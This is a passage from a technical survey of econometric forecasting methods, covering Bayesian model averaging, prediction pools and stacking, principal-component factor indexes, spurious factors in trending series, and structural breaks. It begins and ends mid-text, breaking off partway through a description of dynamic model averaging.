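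A forecaster who expects about m predictors can set w = m/N instead. Steel prefers to treat w as unknown, with a Beta(1, (N − m)/m) prior, which keeps the same expected model size but spreads probability much more widely over the possible sizes. If m is N/2, every size from zero to N has the same probability, and models of the same size are equally probable. Treating w as unknown also adjusts for the number of candidates. As the forecaster adds useless predictors to the list, the posterior probability of including any given one falls, which doesn't happen when w is fixed.

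Many economists set m to 7, following a well-known study of economic growth. Steel suspects that this number comes from computing limits in earlier work, and recommends checking how much the results change with other values. Setting m very low can make predictions worse. Steel cites Giannone and colleagues (2018), who found this effect on several economic datasets when priors were tightly focused on small models.

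### Inclusion probabilities and near-duplicates

A predictor's inclusion probability is the total posterior probability of the models that contain it. In the example it is 0.68 + 0.12 = 0.80 for A and 0.31 for B. Inclusion probabilities summarise a huge set of models with one number per predictor, but they are easy to misread when predictors overlap.

Suppose the panel also contains A*, a near-copy of A that fits equally well and adds nothing when A is already in the model. If all eight possible models now have the same prior probability, the inclusion probability is 0.47 for A, 0.47 for A* and 0.23 for B. A now looks doubtful, although the probability that the model contains A, A* or both has risen from 0.80 to 0.89. A's inclusion probability falls because A* can replace it in a model, and adding A* also lowers the inclusion probability of B.

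This matters to anyone who uses inclusion probabilities to choose predictors. In *An Embarrassment of Riches*, Eklund and Karlsson (2007) try Barbieri and Berger's rule of keeping every predictor with an inclusion probability of at least ½. Barbieri and Berger proved that this rule often gives the best single model for prediction, for example when the predictors are uncorrelated. In the example with A*, the rule would keep no predictors, even though the model with none has a posterior probability below 1%.

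The same effect is built into the prior when some topics have more series than others. Koop and Potter (2003), in *Forecasting in Large Macroeconomic Panels Using Bayesian Model Averaging*, count 28 employment series in Stock and Watson's 2002 panel and nine on retail and manufacturing sales. If every series has a 5% prior chance of inclusion, the chance of including at least one is 76% for employment and 37% for sales. This difference comes from how finely statistical agencies divide each topic, not from any view about what predicts y.

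Edward George named this problem dilution and suggested priors that reduce the probability of models that closely resemble many others. Durlauf and colleagues applied the idea to economic growth by giving equal prior probability to theories instead of individual models. The choice of prior seems to matter more for interpretation than for forecasting. Steel reports that Moser and Hofmarcher compared a uniform prior with a dilution prior on growth data and found similar predictive accuracy but very different inclusion probabilities. Because A and A* predict nearly the same thing, how the weight is split between them has little effect on the forecast.

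### Searching a model space too large to list

To sample the promising models, a computer can take a random walk that favours those with high posterior probability. Eklund and Karlsson use a version of this method, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, with these steps:

1. Start from any model.
2. Propose a similar one. Either pick a predictor at random and drop it if the model contains it or add it if not, or swap a predictor in the model for one outside it.
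3. Multiply the proposed model's marginal likelihood by its prior probability, and divide by the same product for the current model.
4. If this ratio is above 1, move to the proposed model. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Repeat many thousands of times.

In the first example, the ratio for going from A alone to A and B together is 8/45, so the chain accepts that move 18% of the time. It always accepts the reverse move. In the long run, the share of time the chain spends at each model equals that model's posterior probability. The sum over all 2^N models cancels in the ratio, so the method doesn't have to compute it.

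Swaps help when predictors are near-duplicates. To replace A with A* without a swap, the chain would first have to accept a model with both, which it does 9% of the time, or with neither, which it does 2% of the time. With many correlated predictors, a chain without swaps may stay in one region of the model space for a long time.

The forecaster can estimate each model's weight from how often the chain visited it, or compute the exact product of prior and marginal likelihood for each visited model and rescale the products to add up to one. Steel cites García-Donato and Martínez-Beneito, who showed that visit counts can be more precise because the method used to search for good models can bias the rescaled weights. If the two sets of weights disagree, the chain probably hasn't run long enough.

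Neither set shows how much probability lies in models the chain never visited. Eklund and Karlsson estimate this by running a second chain from a random starting point, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by marking some animals and counting how many of those they catch again. If the first chain already visited most of the models the second one finds, it probably covered most of the posterior probability.

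Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Griffin and colleagues, whose work Steel describes, handled 22,576 candidate predictors with 60 observations, using an algorithm that tunes its own proposals. But even a good search only finds the posterior probabilities that follow from the priors and the data, so it doesn't ensure that the weights are right.

### What the method guarantees

BMA gives the lowest possible expected squared error if one of the models generated the data and the priors are right. The proof is short. For any forecast f that uses the observed data,

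expected squared error = Var(y_new | data) + (E[y_new | data] − f)²

where y_new is the value to predict. The forecaster can't reduce the first term. The second is zero when f is the conditional mean of y_new, and under the assumptions this mean is exactly the BMA forecast. Steel credits the result to Min and Zellner (1993). Under similar assumptions, BMA's forecast distribution has an expected log score at least as good as any single model's, and its intervals contain the outcome at least as often as they should.

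The condition that the priors are right is demanding. It means that the guarantee holds on average over many problems, with the true model and its coefficients drawn from the forecaster's prior distributions. In any particular problem, another method may do better. A forecaster who knew the true model would beat BMA, but forecasters seldom know it.

The other condition is that the list of models includes the true one. Statisticians call this situation M-closed. In an M-complete problem, the forecaster could write down the true model but leaves it off the list, perhaps because it is too hard to compute. In an M-open problem, nobody can write it down. Steel considers the M-open case more realistic for economics, where no regression on a list of published series is likely to be true. Francis Diebold pointed out in 1991 that BMA's point forecasts could perform poorly in large samples when the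 true model is not on the list.

### When no model is true

If every model is wrong, then as data accumulate BMA still shifts all the weight to the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. This divergence is the average amount per observation by which a model's log score falls short of the true distribution's. BMA therefore ends up selecting one model instead of averaging several, even if the second-best model is almost as good and makes different mistakes.

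Suppose two models have the same prior probability, and one fits better than the other by 0.05 log-likelihood units per observation. After T observations, the odds in favour of the better-fitting model are e^(0.05T) to 1.

| Observations T | Odds for the better model | Its BMA weight |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 20 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 120 | 400 to 1 | 0.998 |
| 400 | 5 × 10⁸ to 1 | 1.000 |

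For models with normal errors, an advantage of 0.05 means that the better model's typical error is about 5% smaller. After ten years of monthly data, BMA gives the other model almost no weight. But if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combination with the lowest mean squared error gives the better model a weight of only 0.55. This combination's mean squared error is 21% lower than the better model's, and BMA misses nearly all of that gain.

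With 12 observations, the prior dominates the evidence. A forecaster who began with odds of 3 to 1 against the better model would still prefer the worse one. The g-prior's penalty for extra predictors can also outweigh the evidence. If the better model has one more predictor and g = 12, the penalty divides that model's odds by √13 ≈ 3.6, which reverses the ranking.

The table assumes the advantage is exactly 0.05 at every observation, but in real data it varies, so chance can decide which model is favored. An example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) has two models that set the probability of an event at 0.2 and 0.8, when the true probability lies between them. Suppose the event is heads on a fair coin, so both models are equally wrong. If 100 tosses give 55 heads, the odds for the second model are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. A split at least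 this uneven, in either direction, occurs 37% of the time.

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) points out that when models are equally wrong, the posterior can switch back and forth between them forever, even as more data arrive. Evolutionary biologists who use Bayesian methods to reconstruct how species are related often get implausibly high probabilities for one family tree. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) shows that this behaviour can produce such results when all the candidate models are wrong to nearly the same degree.

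The problem also appears in macroeconomics. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, re-examined nine versions of a model that central banks widely use for policy analysis. On the original data, one version had a posterior probability of 0.99. The researchers then built 1,000 artificial datasets by resampling blocks of the real one. In 35% of these, some version had a probability above 0.99, but five different versions exceeded 0.99 at least once.

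Oelrich and colleagues also derived the variance of the log odds between two regressions. It is larger when the models' best approximations to the data are far apart, when each has many predictors that the other lacks, and when both underestimate the noise. Shared predictors don't add to it. Many subsets of one list of predictors overlap, so averaging over them is safer than averaging over a few very different models.

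### Choosing weights by forecast performance

The main reply to these problems is to stop asking which model is true and to choose the weights that would have produced the best combined forecasts. Geweke and Amisano call the result an optimal prediction pool. Each model j gives a probability density p_j(y_t) for the next value using only earlier data, and the forecaster picks nonnegative weights w_j, adding up to one, that maximise

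Σ_t log [Σ_j w_j p_j(y_t)]

Hall and Mitchell proposed this criterion in 2007. BMA multiplies each model's densities over the whole history and then compares the products, so a few bad periods can eliminate a model. A pool instead mixes the models' densities in each period and then multiplies the mixtures, so a model that does badly overall can keep some weight if it does well when the others fail.

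With 55 heads in 100 tosses, BMA gives almost all the weight to the second model and forecasts a 0.80 probability of heads on the next toss. The pool has weights of 0.42 and 0.58, which give a probability of 0.55. This is much closer to the true probability of 0.50, although the pool uses the same two models.

Geweke and Amisano show that the best weights converge to fixed values as data accumulate, and that usually several of them are positive. If one of the models is true, its weight in the pool converges to one, as it does in BMA, so not assuming a true model does no harm in the long run. In their application to daily S&P 500 returns, models that were clearly inferior on their own had positive weights in the best pool.

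Stacking applies the same idea to data in general. The forecaster leaves out one observation at a time, predicts it with each model fitted to the rest, and chooses the weights that give the best combined predictions. David Wolpert introduced the method in 1992, and early versions minimised the squared error of point forecasts. Yao and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions and used an approximation that avoids refitting every model for each omitted observation. They recommend stacking over BMA when the true model isn't among the candidates. Pools have an advantage for time series because they never use later observations to predict earlier ones.

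Stacking also has a partial Bayesian justification. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) proves that stacking gives the best decision in large samples when a true model exists outside the list and the forecaster could specify it. The proof doesn't extend to M-open problems, which have no specified distribution for taking the expectation.

A model's weight in a forecast pool isn't the probability that the model is true. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) distinguishes combining forecasts, which aims for the best forecast, from model averaging, which also measures uncertainty about the models. A forecaster who wants to know which predictors matter still needs something like BMA. Katz (2026) argues in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* that for routine forecasting, a stacking weight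 or a difference in forecast scores is often more useful than a posterior probability, because forecasting teams keep finding new candidate models and so never have a complete list.

*Practical considerations for optimal weights in density forecast combination* finds that when the weights are estimated from only a few past forecast periods, the optimisation often gives all the weight to one model, which pooling was meant to avoid. In the coin example, the share of heads after five tosses is at most 0.2 or at least 0.8 in 37.5% of cases, and the best pool then contains only one model. The paper recommends reserving extra data for estimating the weights. A forecaster with a short series may have none to spare, but equal weights need no estimation.

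Pools also need a manageable list of models, since nobody can estimate 2¹⁰⁰ weights, whereas BMA's formula directly gives the relative weight of any two models. According to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), the forecast distributions from fixed pools are also miscalibrated in general, so events they give a 10% chance don't happen 10% of the time. Some newer methods let the weights change over time by discounting old evidence.

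### Averaging over principal components

Koop and Potter combine BMA with diffusion indexes by turning the panel into principal components and applying BMA to these instead of the original series. The usual diffusion-index forecast keeps only the leading components, which may not be the ones that predict y best. Averaging over all subsets of components lets minor ones enter too. When Koop and Potter searched for the best single model of US inflation, one version of their method picked the components ranked 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 11.

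Components also suit BMA because they are uncorrelated. Near-duplicate series mostly merge into the same component, which reduces dilution. For a given noise variance, and with independent prior inclusion probabilities, whether one component belongs in the model doesn't depend on which others are included. The computer can therefore draw a whole model at once instead of changing one predictor at a time, which makes the search faster.

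Koop and Potter used 162 quarterly US series from 1959 to 2001, with two lags of each, so there were more predictors than quarters and nearly as many usable components as quarters. They tried three priors on which components to include:

- Every component has a probability of ½.
- Each component's probability is proportional to its eigenvalue, so minor components are unlikely to enter.
- Components have a probability of ½ if they are among the leading ones that together explain 99.9% of the panel's variance, and zero otherwise.

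With the first prior and g = T, the model for GDP growth had about 90 components on average, and the single best model had 118. Forecasts from this prior were much less accurate than those from an autoregression. With the third prior, the average was only about four components.

The minor components may be fitting noise. Koop and Potter suggest that they contain real information, and note that the first 100 components explain 78% of the past variance of GDP growth, compared with 23% for the first ten, but adding 90 useless components would be expected to raise the figure to nearly 70% by chance. The g-prior formula also points to overfitting. If y were pure noise and a forecaster could pick the best 118 out of 164 uncorrelated components, those left out would account for only about 1% of y's variance. With g = 165, the model with the 118 chosen components would have a marginal likelihood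 more than a trillion times that of the model with no predictors. The penalty for model size fails when there are almost as many candidates as observations, unless g is much larger. Koop and Potter's results are consistent with overfitting, because with g = N² the average number of components dropped to about four even under the first prior.

For uncorrelated predictors, Stock and Watson showed in their 2012 study of shrinkage methods that the whole procedure comes down to one formula. BMA multiplies each least-squares coefficient by a factor that depends on its t-statistic, t:

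ψ(t) = p b φ(bt) / {(1 + g) × [p b φ(bt) + (1 − p) φ(t)]}, with b = √(g/(1 + g))

Here p is the prior probability of inclusion, φ is the standard normal density, and g is the inverse of the g used so far. The prior variance of a coefficient is now σ²/(gT), so a small g means a vague prior. Koop and Potter also define g this way, but their values appear above in the usual, uninverted form.

The factor is the product of two quantities. One is the posterior probability that the predictor belongs in the model, and the other is the g-prior's shrinkage, 1/(1 + g). With p = 0.1 and g = 0.05, which is 20 in the usual convention, the values are:

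| t-statistic | Inclusion probability | Factor ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

BMA almost removes predictors with a t-statistic of 1 and barely changes the coefficients of those with a t-statistic of 5. A significance test instead keeps a coefficient in full if its t-statistic is above some threshold and drops it otherwise, so a tiny change in the data can add or remove a predictor. A diffusion-index forecast with five factors is another special case, where the multiplier is 1 for the first five components and 0 for the rest, whatever their t-statistics.

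Stock and Watson prove that the formula describes BMA's forecasts in large samples even if the data violate the method's assumptions, such as independent normal errors. The theorem doesn't show that the forecasts will be accurate. At longer horizons, forecasts cover overlapping periods, so their errors are correlated and ordinary t-statistics are unreliable. The theorem suggests that forecasters can instead use t-statistics that allow for this correlation.

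In their application, Stock and Watson estimated p and g from the data for each series they wanted to predict, and the resulting weights varied a lot. With 100 components available, the first five received at least 90% of the total squared weight for 26% of the series, which made BMA similar to an ordinary diffusion-index forecast. For another quarter of the series, the first five received about 5% or less, no more than they would get if all 100 components had equal weight.

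## Few, short, trending or broken series: what theory and simulations show

The guarantees for diffusion indexes and BMA assume stationary series with stable relations, and most also require a large panel. Many panels do not meet these conditions because their series duplicate one another, cover few periods, trend, or change behaviour partway through. Theory and simulations show how much each fault reduces accuracy and how much the available fixes help.

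### Near-copies and the effective number of series

In the equal-loading example, each series gets a fifth of its variance from one factor, and an index of 200 series shares 98% of its variance with that factor, provided the noise is independent across series. If the 200 series instead form 10 groups of 20 near-copies, such as 20 versions of one price index, averaging within a group removes almost no noise. The panel is then only about as informative as 10 series, and the index shares about 10/(10 + 4) = 71% of its variance with the factor.

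Most related series are not exact copies. If noise has a correlation of ρ within groups of m series and none between groups, the index is as accurate as one built from this many independent series:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| Noise correlation within groups (N = 200, m = 20) | Effective number of series | Share of the index's variance due to the factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.98 |
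| 0.1 | 69 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.71 |

Near-copies also create false factors. With exact copies, the covariance matrix of the 200 series has one eigenvalue of 56 and nine of 16, and the rest are zero. Only the first belongs to the real factor. The other nine come from noise shared within groups of 20 series, but any criterion that uses eigenvalues would count them as factors.

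Uneven duplication is worse. If 100 of the 200 series are copies of one series and the other 100 are distinct, the first principal component mostly follows the copied series, because that series' noise has a larger eigenvalue than the factor. The component shares only 28% of its variance with the factor. Deleting 99 of the copies would raise this to 96%.

Boivin and Ng studied less extreme cases in 12,150 simulated designs, with 1,000 runs of each. They started with 20 to 60 clean series and added up to 15 noisier ones, along with others whose noise was correlated with that of the clean series. Correlated noise made both the factors and the forecasts worse. Adding the noisier series helped at first. Boivin and Ng say these become harmful at about 22 series, but under their fitted equation the gain peaks at about 11 and is gone by 22. The figure of 22 is also an extrapolation, since no design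 had more than 15 noisier series.

In another of their simulations, the choice of series determined which factor the forecaster found. One factor drove 20 series strongly and a second drove another 20 less strongly. Each factor predicted a different target, and the two targets were equally predictable. With one component, the forecast of the second target missed the best possible forecast by 1.07 times the variance of the predictable part, so a constant would have done better. With two components, the figure fell to 0.30. Adding 60 series weakly related to the factors barely improved the estimated factors, and adding 40 series of pure noise barely harmed them.

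Dropping near-copies can improve forecasts, but the result depends on how the noise in each series is estimated. In a backtest of 12-month forecasts for four measures of real activity, Boivin and Ng removed series whose noise closely matched another's, which left 33 of 147. The average mean squared error relative to an autoregression fell from 0.76 to 0.72. They had estimated the noise by first removing six factors from the panel. When they removed three instead, the relative error was 0.94. They also estimated the noise from the whole sample, which a forecaster at the time could not have had. Giving noisy series less weight was more robust for real activity (0.66 and 0.71 in the two versions), but its forecasts of four price series were worse than those from the unweighted index.

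### Factors that reach only a few series

Copying makes a factor look stronger than it is. The opposite problem is a real factor that few series respond to. Suppose a factor reaches n of the N series, each with a fifth of its variance from the factor as before, and the rest are independent noise. Random-matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues of large noisy tables, gives the share of the estimated factor's variance that comes from the real one:

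share = 1 − (c + s)/(s(s + 1)), with c = N/T and s = n/4

The formula applies when s is larger than √c. Below that threshold the share is zero, because the largest eigenvalue due to noise hides the factor.

| Series the factor reaches (of 200) | Share with T = 120 | Share with T = 24 | Share with T = 120 after dropping the other series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
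| 20 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |

These entries are limits for large panels, so the smaller ones are approximate. They show that irrelevant series do little harm to the estimate of a strong factor but can hide a weak one, which is much more likely in a short sample. With 24 periods, principal components can't find a factor that drives 10 of the 200 series.

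The last column assumes that the forecaster knows which series to drop, but in practice the forecaster has to estimate this from the data. *Does Principal Component Analysis Preserve the Sparsity in Sparse Weak Factor Models?* (2023) estimates which series have zero loadings and suggests dropping them when estimating a weak factor, an approach similar to earlier work by Giglio and colleagues. A forecaster who selects series and estimates loadings from the same few observations will often drop the wrong series.

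Weak loadings also affect tests of whether the factors improve forecasts. In 2023, Bai and Ng published a theory of how weak loadings affect ordinary principal components. The forecast tests that Margaritella and Stauskas examine, most of which Jean-Yves Pitarakis proposed, need somewhat stronger loadings than that theory requires, because a backtest re-estimates the factors at every date.

### Short series and the forecast combination puzzle

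Stock and Watson's simulations included panels of 50 series over only 25 periods. They compared forecasts from estimated factors with forecasts from the true factors, using the same 25 periods to estimate the coefficients in both. The mean squared difference between the two forecasts was 10% of the mean square of the true-factor forecast with two factors, and 35% with five. Choosing the number of factors was riskier than estimating them. With two true factors and up to ten allowed, two of Bai and Ng's criteria kept the difference at 10%, but a third, which penalizes extra factors less, chose too many and raised it to 72%.

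Model averaging has a similar problem with weights. In practice, a plain average of several forecasts is often more accurate than a weighted one, even though in theory a forecaster who knows the variances and correlations of the forecasts' errors can calculate weights that beat the plain average. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle.

The explanation takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors e₁ and e₂. Let w be the weight on the first, w* the best possible weight, and V the variance of e₁ − e₂. Then

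mean squared error at w = mean squared error at w* + (w − w*)²V

Equal weights therefore raise the mean squared error by (½ − w*)²V above M, its value at w*. Estimating the weight from n past errors amounts to a regression with one coefficient, so for normal errors it raises the mean squared error above M by M/(n − 2) on average. This increase is large when n is small, whereas the increase from equal weights doesn't depend on n.

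The table shows how many past forecasts are needed before estimated weights perform better, when the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| How much smaller the better forecast's typical error is | Best weight on it | Past forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.55 | 287 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 70 |
| 20% | 0.71 | 17 |
| 30% | 0.82 | 8 |

When combining two forecasts, one only slightly better than the other, a forecaster would need 24 years of monthly forecasts to gain anything from estimating the weight. Estimation helps sooner when one forecast is much worse. Combining more forecasts means estimating more weights. With m forecasts and n past errors, estimation raises the mean squared error by a proportion (m − 1)/(n − m), or 90% for 10 forecasts and 20 past errors.

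Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis gave this explanation in 2009, in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. They recommended that anyone estimating weights ignore the correlations between errors and weight each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error. In the 5% example, this cuts the sampling variance of the weight by about three quarters. It also moves the target weight from 0.55 to 0.53, which hardly matters. With 40 past forecasts, the rule adds about a quarter as much mean squared error, compared with the optimal weights, as full estimation does, and about twice as much as equal weights do.

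Gerda Claeskens and colleagues added in 2016 that estimated weights can bias a combined forecast even if every individual forecast is unbiased. This is because estimated weights are random and can be correlated with the forecasts they multiply, while the usual formulas treat them as fixed.

A forecaster can compromise by moving only part of the way from equal weights to the estimated ones. In the 5% example with 40 past forecasts, it is best to move about 12% of the way, but this lowers the total mean squared error by less than 0.1% compared with equal weights. The forecaster would also have to know w* to choose that percentage. With a short record, it is therefore reasonable to use equal weights and focus on excluding bad forecasts.

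### Trending series and spurious factors

A random walk adds an independent random step each period, so it wanders without returning to any mean. Two unrelated random walks often look strongly correlated because each tends to drift one way for long stretches. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) shows that principal components analysis can find factors that don't exist for the same reason. In a large panel of unrelated random walks, a few components explain nearly all of the variance, and the standard information criteria wrongly indicate that a few factors are present.

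This happens because every random walk has the same mix of slow and fast movement. Over a sample of fixed length, a cosine that completes half a cycle accounts, on average, for the largest part of a random walk's variance. A cosine with one full cycle accounts for a quarter as much, one with one and a half cycles a ninth as much, and so on. Each series has its own random weight, positive or negative, on each wave. The first principal component is the shape that explains the most variance across the panel, so it is the half-cycle wave, and the random weights on that wave become its loadings.

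The variance of the kth wave is proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the kth component's share is 6/(π²k²). Onatski and Wang (2024), in *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots*, confirm these shares for random walks that the forecaster hasn't standardised. Forecasters normally do standardise, which changes the shares. The proof in Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Supplement to "Spurious Factor Analysis"*, gives the limit for standardised series as the expected value of

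(z_k²/k²) / (z₁² + z₂²/4 + z₃²/9 + …)

where each z is an independent standard normal variable. Evaluating this numerically gives the last column of the table.

| Component | Share of variance, raw random walks | Share of variance, standardised random walks |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61% | 44% |
| Second | 15% | 18% |
| Third | 7% | 9% |
| First three | 83% | 71% |

Standardising lowers the first share because it reduces the weight of the series that wandered furthest, which the half-cycle wave tends to fit best.

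If the variable being forecast, y, is another unrelated random walk, the first three components explain 71% of its past variance on average, although they contain no information about its future changes. BMA does not correct for this, because its marginal likelihood formula treats the regression errors as independent over time, and errors from a random walk are strongly dependent. With 50 observations and g = 50, a model with one predictor and an R² of 0.44 has a marginal likelihood about 140,000 times that of the model with no predictors.

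The variance shares are limiting values, but simulations of moderate size come close to them. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The walk's first five principal components were cosines of increasing frequency and decreasing amplitude, and the largest components explained slightly more variance than the theory predicts.

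A series doesn't have to be an exact random walk to cause the problem. Onatski and Wang describe how the economist Harald Uhlig discovered it in a panel of 245 quarterly series from 1980 to 2007, even though a standard test rejected the random-walk hypothesis for about half of them. Uhlig generated unrelated artificial series that were about as persistent as the real ones and extracted factors from both sets. The factors explained such similar shares of the variance in each set that he first suspected a coding error.

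To cover such cases, Onatski and Wang let each series return slowly to its mean. In one example, with a sample of 111 quarters, each series keeps between 91% and 100% of its distance from the mean each quarter, and the first spurious component explains 38% of the variance. In their simulations of such panels with only 20 series and 20 periods, the first component's share typically differed from the theoretical limit by 22% of its value, so the effect doesn't require a large panel. They conjecture that sampling slow processes frequently also produces the effect. If so, switching from yearly to monthly observations wouldn't remove it.

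A spurious component can appear even when the series are mostly independent noise and contain only a small random walk. In Onatski and Wang's supplement, with 100 series and 100 periods, one starts to emerge when the random walk's steps have a standard deviation just 3% of the noise's. At 6%, the first component shares about 75% of its variance with the half-cycle wave.

Onatski and Wang advise always comparing the results for levels with those for differences. A factor that changes shape when the sample grows is another warning sign. A real factor's values for 2010 should change little when five more years of data are added, whereas a spurious half-cycle wave stretches to fill the longer sample.

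### What differencing cures and what it costs

Differencing a random walk leaves only its independent steps, so the spurious waves disappear. With 100 unrelated series and 100 periods, differencing reduces the first component's share from about 44% to 4%. With 20 series and 20 periods, the share after differencing is still a little under 20%, because some of the series will be correlated by chance. A forecaster with a small panel should therefore compare the first component's share with its share in pure noise of the same dimensions.

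Differencing can also remove most of a real factor. Suppose a slow factor keeps 95% of its value from one period to the next and accounts for a fifth of each series' variance, and the rest is measurement error that is independent over time. Differencing reduces the factor's variance from 0.2 to 0.02 and raises the error variance from 0.8 to 1.6. The forecaster then needs 320 series in differences, compared with 16 in levels, to get an index that shares 80% of its variance with the factor. If the error also moves slowly, the loss is smaller.

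Differencing also discards information about levels. If two series grow together in the long run, a gap between them may predict that one will catch up, but the differenced data no longer show the gap. A method Bai and Ng published in 2004 recovers some of this information by estimating factors from the differences and then summing these estimates over time, but the summing also accumulates estimation error.

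Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2026), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, object that the choice between levels and differences is too abrupt. A series that keeps 99% of its value each period behaves much like a random walk, but the usual procedure leaves it in levels and differences the random walk, so the two resulting series have little in common.

Their method treats every series in the same way:

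1. Regress the series on a constant and p of its own past values, the latest of them from h periods earlier.
2. Keep the residuals, which are the errors in predicting the series h periods ahead.
3. Compute the principal components of the residuals.

The residuals are stationary for a wide range of trends, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which series trend or how. For monthly data, Hamilton and colleagues recommend h = 24 and p = 12. A two-year forecast error combines many monthly shocks, which makes outliers less extreme. In their example, 10% of the shocks have a standard deviation five times as large as the others. The probability of a residual more than four standard deviations from zero falls from 1.4% at a one-month horizon to 0.005% at two years.

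Two-year errors in neighbouring months overlap, so they are highly correlated over time, which can bring the spurious factors back. In simulations by Hamilton and colleagues, two-year errors worked well with 50 years of data, but for shorter samples they recommend a horizon of one year or one month. For quarterly data they recommend h = 8 and p = 4. With five years of data, these settings would leave only nine residuals per series from a regression with five coefficients. Setting h = 1 would leave 16, but these residuals would be close to ordinary differences, and the method would have little advantage.

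### Breaks in the loadings

Differencing does nothing about changes in how series respond to a factor. Suppose series i has loading λ_i before some date and λ_i + δ_i afterwards. Let D_t be 0 before the date and 1 after it. The series is then

x_it = λ_i F_t + δ_i (D_t F_t) + e_it

This is a model with two factors and constant loadings. The second factor, D_t F_t, is zero until the break and equal to the first after it. Jörg Breitung and Sandra Eickmeier showed in 2011 that such breaks greatly inflate the number of factors estimated with the usual criteria, and proposed tests for the breaks.

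For example, if half of the 200 series in the equal-loading panel stop responding to the factor midway through the sample, the covariance matrix for the whole period has eigenvalues of 27.0 and 4.6, and all the others are 0.8. There was only one factor, but the second eigenvalue grows with the number of series, as a real factor's would.

A forecaster who keeps both components loses little, because together they still contain the original factor and only one extra coefficient has to be estimated. Keeping only the first component is worse, because after the break it responds to the factor only 62% as strongly as before. If y's response to the factor hasn't changed, a regression over the whole sample will understate the predictable movement in y after the break by about 28%, even when noise in the index is negligible. The best number of components for forecasting can therefore be larger than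 the true number of factors.

Small changes in the loadings do much less harm when they are independent across series, because they mostly average out. In a simulation by Stock and Watson with 250 series, 100 periods and five factors, every loading followed its own random walk. By the end of the sample, the accumulated changes were larger than a typical starting value. The estimated factors still captured 86% of the variance of the true ones, compared with 97% when loadings were constant. Forecasts from the estimated factors stayed close to forecasts from the true factors.

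These faults do more damage together. Stock and Watson also made the factors persistent and lagged, correlated the noise, added irrelevant series and allowed too many factors. The mean squared difference between the forecasts from estimated and true factors then rose from 4% to 43% of the true-factor forecast's mean square, even when the forecasting equation used the correct number of factors.

Brandon Bates and colleagues, including Stock and Watson, found in 2013 that principal components tolerate more instability than the original theorem allowed. In their simulations, changing loadings had a limited effect on the factors and forecasts but a larger effect on the estimated number of factors. Principal components can't average out a large change that affects many series on the same date.

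In economic panels, the series that a factor affects can change over time. *Does Principal Component Analysis Preserve the Sparsity in Sparse Weak Factor Models?* compares two halves of a macroeconomic sample. In the second half, the first factor affected fewer series, while the second factor affected many new ones, most of them prices. An index labelled "real activity" or "prices" from early data may therefore measure something else later.

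### How much old data to keep after a break

Discarding all the data from before a known break doesn't always give the best forecast. The simplest case is estimating a mean, such as an average growth rate. Suppose the mean shifts by δ at the break, with T₁ observations before it and T₂ after it, and the noise has variance σ².

Using only the later observations gives an unbiased estimate with variance σ²/T₂. Using all of them reduces the variance to σ²/(T₁ + T₂) but adds a bias of δT₁/(T₁ + T₂). Comparing the two mean squared errors, the full sample is better when

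δ²/σ² < 1/T₁ + 1/T₂

With 20 periods before the break and 4 after, the right-hand side is 0.30, so the forecaster should keep the old data if the shift is below about 0.55 standard deviations of the noise.

The right-hand side times σ² is the sampling variance of the estimated shift, so the rule is to keep the old data unless the true shift is larger than the standard error of its estimate. A test at the 5% level usually detects a break only if the estimated shift is at least about twice its standard error, or 1.07 standard deviations here. Shifts between 0.55 and 1.07 standard deviations make the old data harmful, but the test will usually miss them.

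A weighted average of the means before and after the break does better than either mean alone. The best weight on the pre-break mean is (1/T₂)/(δ²/σ² + 1/T₁ + 1/T₂). The table shows the mean squared error of each estimate with T₁ = 20 periods before the break, T₂ = 4 after it, and σ² = 1.

| Shift δ | All observations | Only those after the break | Best weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
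| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.82 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The best weight depends on δ, which the forecaster has to estimate from the same four observations. When the shift is unknown, discarding the old data is safer because the error stays at 0.25 however large the shift is. Forecasting the next value adds the noise variance of 1 to all of these errors, so at a shift of 0.55 the best weighted average lowers the total only from 1.25 to 1.15.

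The case for using data from before a break is stronger when a regression has more coefficients. Four observations, for example, are too few to estimate five coefficients. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that the best window for estimating a regression often starts before the break. They also proposed averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths, which avoids choosing a single break date.

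### Letting the model weights change

Dynamic model averaging, which Adrian Raftery and colleagues published in 2010, discounts old evidence gradually instead of cutting it off at a date. It is a version of BMA for situations in which the best model may change. In each period the forecaster does the following:

1. Raise every model's current weight to a power α slightly below 1, and rescale the weights to add up to one. This moves them a little toward equality.
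2. Forecast the next value with these weights.
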